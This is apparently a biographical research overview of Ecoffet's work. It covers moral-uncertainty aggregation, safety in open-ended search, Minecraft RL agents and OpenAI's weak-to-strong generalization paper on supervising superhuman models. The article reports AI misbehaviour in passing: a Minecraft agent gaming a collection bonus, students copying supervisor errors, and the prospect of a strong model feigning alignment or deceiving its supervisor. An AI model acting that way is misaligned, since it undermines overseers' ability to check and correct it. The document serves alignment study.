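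Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, question the use of fixed credences. In their example, a small robot in a burning building must choose between saving an unconscious patient and saving a store of insulin. The country is under military blockade, and the insulin could save many lives, but only if the blockade lasts, which the robot can't reliably predict. Szabo and Modgil would therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates the insulin, but not when it evaluates the patient.

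This breaks Arrow's first demand. Suppose two theories score option A at 10 and 2, and option B at 9 and 1, so both rank A higher. If the credences are 10% and 90% for A but 50% each for B, the totals are 2.8 and 5, and B wins. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't regard it as a reason to ignore context. The result is still awkward, because the robot takes an option that both theories rank lower.

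In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) apply proportionality to a series of decisions. Majority rule lets 51% of the voters win every time, whereas under the paper's rules a group with 20% of the votes that always agrees should get its way in about a fifth of the decisions. They suggest using these rules with moral theories as the voters. But voters can only approve or disapprove of an option, so a minority theory might win trivial decisions and lose the ones that matter most to it.

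Language models offer a new way to turn ethical theories into scores. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) cite Ecoffet and Lehman's paper. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to evaluate actions from five ethical viewpoints, then merged the evaluations into an extra reward for an RL agent. In one test, a robot fetching milk mostly learned to comfort crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones, although a handwritten reward worked better. The language model's output sometimes mentioned a sleeping baby to the right but still recommended going right, when going up would have brought the robot just as close to the milk. In a driving task, a handwritten reward for rescuing people led to many collisions, and the merged evaluations gave a better balance between rescuing people and avoiding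 collisions.

Dubey and colleagues compared their merging method with majority voting, averaging and taking the highest score, but not with Nash or variance voting. Their method goes against proportional say because it gives less weight to theories that conflict with the others, whatever their credence.

Other researchers work with the language model's own reasoning. *MoralReason* (2025) describes a way to train models to reason consistently as utilitarians, deontologists or virtue ethicists, using 680 ambiguous scenarios. This method could provide the separate theories, but it doesn't combine them. *MET* (2026) uses a prompt that lets the model choose among several ways of handling moral uncertainty, such as following the most probable theory, avoiding the most harmful outcome or maximizing expected value. Maximizing expected value requires the common scale that Ecoffet and Lehman could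 not find.

### Safety in open-ended search

*Open Questions* is a discussion paper with no experiments. It concerns searches that collect whatever is new and interesting, an approach Lehman and Stanley had recommended for ambitious goals. Clune had proposed using such a search to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Ecoffet and colleagues asked how to make the results safe.

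They distinguished three levels. The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants, which normally includes not causing harm. The explicit incentives are the pressures the experimenter builds into the search. The agent incentives are the goals the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn. In most machine learning, the explicit incentive is a fairly direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, an engineer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, it is more of a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something valuable. The researchers compared the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules without designing the products.

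Their main example was biological evolution, which they treated as if its ideal objective had been to create beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentives were only to survive and reproduce, which seem unrelated to that goal. Humans have different incentives again, such as hunger and sexual desire. These once served survival and reproduction, but people in rich countries now die more often of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, and birth control separates sex from reproduction.

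Ecoffet and colleagues argued that such a gap, which AI safety researchers usually treat as a danger, was a good thing in this case. Because people are not bound to maximize their number of descendants, they can reflect on their desires and pursue things like justice, love and art. A society that cared only about reproduction would cut these as inefficient. It may therefore be desirable for the products of an open-ended search to outgrow the incentives that created them.

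But the example counts as a success only because humans are judging it. If evolution had been a designer who wanted as many descendants as possible, birth control would be a serious alignment failure, and people who build AGI would be in that designer's position. Ecoffet and colleagues recognized part of this problem when they wrote that safety may depend on whether the new agents have values like ours or respect our moral worth. They added that this may be more likely if moral truths are objective, because intelligent agents could then discover them by reasoning.

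The researchers also described a tension between creativity and control. They imagined one society in which scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and another in which a central agency decides who works on what. The free society would probably discover more, including new weapons. Attempts to control living things have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

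To study the question in computers, Ecoffet and colleagues suggested running an open-ended search for a while and then splitting it into several copies with different random numbers. If the copies produced similar results, the search would be more predictable than it looks. They also proposed a test based on novelty search, in which the algorithm must find as many new robot behaviors as possible without ever trying one that makes the robot hit a wall. This is difficult because a search algorithm normally has to try a behavior to learn that it is bad.

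Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, reviewed the paper soon afterwards in *Alignment Newsletter* #115. Shah thought the problems were reasonable to work on, but expected the work to be very similar to what researchers would need for AGI built with deep RL. In Shah's view, open-ended search made the same problems harder without adding new kinds. Shah was most interested in how an environment shapes the agents that train in it, for instance what would make them risk-averse.

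Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, see a bigger difference. They cite the 2020 paper on creativity and control, and agree that open-ended systems need a different approach to alignment. They define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things an observer could not have predicted from its earlier output, so a safety test goes out of date as the system develops. They also argue that such a system can't be fast, novel and safe at once, so drug discovery should proceed more slowly, while a game designer could accept more risk. They give examples to support this but no experiments.

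*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (ICML 2026) is firmer still. It describes the risks as different in kind from those of static or fixed-task models, and calls for work on them before large-scale deployment. Its abstract and that of Sheth and colleagues open with the same sentence, so it is probably a later version of their paper rather than independent support. Neither paper really refutes Shah, whose comparison was with RL systems powerful enough to count as AGI. Such systems might also learn goals that nobody could predict from their reward.

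## OpenAI: Minecraft agents and the Superalignment team

Ecoffet moved from Uber to OpenAI between June 2020 and June 2021. The paper on open-ended search, dated June 12, 2020, lists Ecoffet at Uber and Clune already at OpenAI. A revised version of the moral-uncertainty paper and a Minecraft paper from June 2021 both list Ecoffet at OpenAI. Uber had announced on May 18, 2020 that it was closing AI Labs. According to Fortune (2020), this was one of several cuts after Uber's ride business fell by 80% in April. These dates don't show whether the closure prompted Ecoffet's move.

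The Org describes Ecoffet's work at OpenAI as the study of emergent behavior in multi-agent RL, meaning unplanned behavior that appears when several agents train together. Two of Ecoffet's new colleagues, Bowen Baker and Ingmar Kanitscheider, had published on this in 2019. Ecoffet's own papers from these years are about single agents in Minecraft.

### Choosing what to practice

In Minecraft, players dig up materials in a world made of blocks and craft them into tools. They need a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron, and an iron one to mine diamonds, so an agent that acts at random will almost never mine a diamond.

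In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues asked an agent to get one of 107 items at a time. It had five minutes to get each item and earned one point if it succeeded. When the researchers chose the items at random, the agent learned to get only 17 of them at least 5% of the time. It spent most of its practice on items that were still far too hard.

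A small bonus for collecting any of the items, whether or not it was requested, raised the number to 43. But the agent could now earn points by gathering easy items instead of looking for the one requested. The researchers therefore dropped the bonus for any item the agent could already get on request more than 10% of the time, and the number rose to about 70.

The last improvement was to choose the requests better. An obvious rule is to practice items with a middling success rate, but this can go wrong. Jungle planks are available only in a jungle, so an agent that starts in one 20% of the time can never succeed more than 20% of the time. The item would look half-learned forever. Kanitscheider and colleagues measured learning progress instead:

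$$\text{learning progress} = |p_{\text{fast}} - p_{\text{slow}}|$$

Here $p_{\text{fast}}$ is a running average of recent success on an item, and $p_{\text{slow}}$ is a smoothed version that lags behind it. When the success rate stops changing, the difference between them goes to zero, even if the rate is only 20%. The method also gave extra weight to items with low success rates, and about 90% of requests then went to the top-scoring 20% of items. The agent learned 82 items.

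The absolute value matters because it also detects skills that are getting worse. In a version that counted only improvements, an agent that got better at finding saplings would be asked for them more often, spend more time above ground, and forget how to mine. The version with the absolute value returned the agent to mining as soon as that skill declined. The researchers pointed out that this prevents detachment, the problem Go-Explore had addressed with its archive.

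They published the study as "partial work". They did only one training run per method, which took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they found little variation between runs. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and Clune conceived the project, and Kanitscheider ran the experiments. Ecoffet's only contribution listed in the paper, shared by all the authors, was turning Minecraft into an RL environment.

### Learning from gameplay videos

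The 2021 agent had shortcuts for crafting and attacking. For the next project, the researchers gave the agent a human player's mouse and keyboard controls and had it take 20 actions a second. At that rate, getting one log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacks at random half the time would do this with probability $(1/2)^{60}$, about one in a billion billion.

People have put a huge amount of Minecraft video online, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved this in three steps:

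1. They paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of this to train a network that infers the action at each moment of a video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network can also look at later frames. If a block disappears, for example, the player was probably hitting it. The network got 90.6% of keypresses right.
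2. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video with actions.
3. They trained a second network, with half a billion weights, to imitate the players. It sees only the frames up to the present, and training minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$, which is small when the policy gives a high probability to the labeled action $a_t$ after the frames $o_1$ to $o_t$.

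The model could chop down trees, swim and hunt, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After more training on recordings of people building a simple house, it made 213 times as many crafting tables and began to make stone tools.

The researchers then used RL to teach a smaller version to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with a reward for each item needed along the way. An agent that started from random weights got almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. The best agent learned to imitate the full set of videos, then videos of the early game, before training with RL. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people given the same goal. It made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games, compared with 12% for people, and was the first agent known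 to have made one. It also needed a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation policy. Without the penalty, it forgot skills such as making a wooden pickaxe before it got far enough to be rewarded for them.

This approach handles hard exploration very differently from Go-Explore, using human habits rather than an archive to bring the agent close enough to a reward to find it. It works well when people have filmed themselves doing the task, but would help much less with a task nobody has done. The labeled recordings were the cheap part of the method, since about 100 hours, costing around $2,000, would probably have been enough.

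Ecoffet is listed sixth of the nine authors, but the order is random except for the four who started the project. According to a note in the paper, everyone worked on it full time for more than six months. Baker, Huizinga and Clune co-wrote both Minecraft papers.

Ecoffet also worked on GPT-4, the large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. They worked in the group responsible for optimization and architecture, and investigated contamination, in which test questions also appear in the training data and inflate the model's scores. As an adversarial tester, they tried to make the model misbehave. They also helped write the announcement and technical paper.

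### Weak models as supervisors

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the Superalignment team. The team published its first paper in December 2023, with Ecoffet among the twelve authors. According to OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the team did the research because OpenAI thought that AI vastly smarter than humans could arrive within ten years and did not know how to control it.

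Companies mostly align language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This depends on whether people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, its human supervisors may not know whether the code is safe to run.

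Nobody could test this directly in 2023, because no such model existed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogy in which a small language model takes the place of the human and a large one takes the place of the smarter system. For each task, they trained three models:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers from half of the data. This weak supervisor then labeled the other half, mistakes included.
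2. They trained a large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. They called its score the strong ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is $(70-60)/(80-60)$, or 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

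A large student model can do better than the labels it learns from. It has already learned a lot from huge amounts of text, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. Suppose the supervisor sorts movie reviews into positive and negative and gets the sarcastic ones wrong. A student that can already recognize sarcasm might learn to tell whether a review is positive, as weak-to-strong generalization requires, or it might learn to predict the supervisor's answers.

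### Results and the confidence loss

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The 22 text datasets included four on ethics, two of which were about deontology and utilitarianism.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
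| Yes-or-no questions about text, 22 datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% when the two models were close in size | Intermediate models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the answers, without the human ratings |

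The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor. In the text tasks, the supervisor's label is a probability $f_w(x)$ that the answer to question $x$ is yes, and the student's own prediction is $f(x)$. The method rounds the student's prediction to a firm yes or no, $\hat{f}(x)$, which is 1 or 0, and trains the student toward a mixture of the two:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x)$$

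The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 and the student gives 0.9, which rounds to 1, ordinary training would pull the student toward 0.3. With the confidence loss, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1$, or about 0.83, so the student's answer is still yes.

With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was not much stronger than its supervisor, which makes sense because it also reinforces the student's own mistakes. To set the cutoff for rounding, the researchers had to know roughly what share of the answers should be yes, which is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

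In chess, increasing the model size in smaller steps helped. The small model supervised a slightly larger one, which then supervised a larger one, and so on. In early tests, this gave only small gains on the text tasks and none on reward modeling.

The students did worst at reward modeling, the task closest to real alignment work because RLHF depends on it. When a student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, raised PGR by about 10 to 20%. Also stopping training when accuracy peaked brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, but the researchers needed the correct answers to know when to stop. They concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further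 research.

### Where the analogy fails

Burns and colleagues described two main ways in which their experiments may be easier than the real problem. One is that future models, trained on so much human writing, will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they could learn to imitate their human supervisors, including their errors. The students in the experiments were not especially good at imitating small models, and larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

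The researchers tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", which made the answer trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 20% to almost zero with ordinary training, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. This is strong evidence that the good results depend on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to copy, which may not be true of human mistakes.

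The other difference is that the large models had probably read human answers to similar questions during their original training. A superhuman skill would not be in any text, so it might be harder to bring out. The paper's experiments with prompts support this concern. When the researchers showed the largest models five examples labeled by the weak supervisor, the models did about as well as after ordinary training on weak labels, or better. So on many of these tasks, there was not much hidden knowledge to bring out. To partly address this concern, the researchers tested image models that had never seen a category label, and the student still did much better than its supervisor.

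PGR can also make weak supervision look more useful than it is. In some of the chess experiments, a student with a very weak supervisor solved fewer puzzles than the same model did with no extra training. The student could still have a positive PGR, because the formula compares it only with the supervisor and the ceiling.

### The plan behind the paper

The team wanted to align a model capable of doing alignment research, then have it work out how to align much smarter systems. An appendix to the paper lists the plan's assumptions. One is that a model fresh from its initial training will not have long-term goals of its own and pretend to be aligned. Another is that moderately superhuman models will be around long enough to finish the research before much more powerful ones arrive.

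Another assumption is that the team can align the superhuman researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving "hard philosophical questions of human values." The objection is that the researcher model would probably have to solve those questions itself, and people would be relying on weak-to-strong generalization for an exceptionally difficult subject, with no obvious way to check the answers. Using the model only for uncontroversial goals, such as longer lives, might avoid this problem, but the plan also calls for the model to align systems of any level of ability, and somebody will have to decide what those systems should value.

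### Ecoffet's part in the paper

The paper marks ten of its twelve authors, including Ecoffet, as primary authors, and describes the work as a joint project of the "Superalignment Generalization team". OpenAI's blog post instead names eight people as authors and lists Ecoffet under "Contributors", together with Sutskever. The repository for the code that OpenAI released with the paper lists Ecoffet first among its authors, so Ecoffet probably did much of the programming for the released version. None of this shows which of the paper's ideas were Ecoffet's. The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2024 and is the most recent publication that ML Anthology lists for Ecoffet.

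### Research on the method in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers confirmed that the basic effect is real but incomplete. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites several mathematical studies from 2025, one of which proves that weak-to-strong generalization can occur even in random feature networks, which are much simpler than GPT-4. But *Trust Functions* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that student models still do worse with weak labels than with correct ones.

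*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this. In its mathematical framework, a student trained on weak labels does not converge on the right answers as the amount of data grows, because the labels are biased and more of them repeat the same bias. Mixing in data from the strong model's earlier training doesn't generally solve the problem, since that data is biased too. The paper proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties, but one that is impractical. Burns and colleagues had similarly written that, with unlimited data, ordinary training should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor.

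One response is to rely on some weak labels more than others. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a classifier estimates whether the strong model can already answer a question, and the method uses the supervisor's label only if the strong model cannot. This helped in all of the paper's experiments, but the strong and weak models differed only in size. The classifier might also fail if a strong model deceived its supervisor. *Trust Functions* instead learns when to trust the supervisor, and reports results nearly as good as training on correct labels.

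Both methods build on the idea behind the confidence loss, that a student should sometimes ignore its supervisor. With either method, somebody still has to decide when the student is right, and for a superhuman model there may be no correct answers to check against.

### After the Superalignment team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left the company. Ecoffet's later work is harder to trace. According to an archived profile, Ecoffet was working on scaling language models (improving them with more computation and data) and had previously done safety research.

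OpenAI's list of contributors to o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, does not include Ecoffet. It does include several of their former co-authors. Baker and Huizinga, for example, tested the model for dangerous behavior, and Pavel Izmailov, Yining Chen and Manas Joglekar from the weak-to-strong paper worked on its reasoning. The list covers only one model, so it doesn't show that Ecoffet had left OpenAI.
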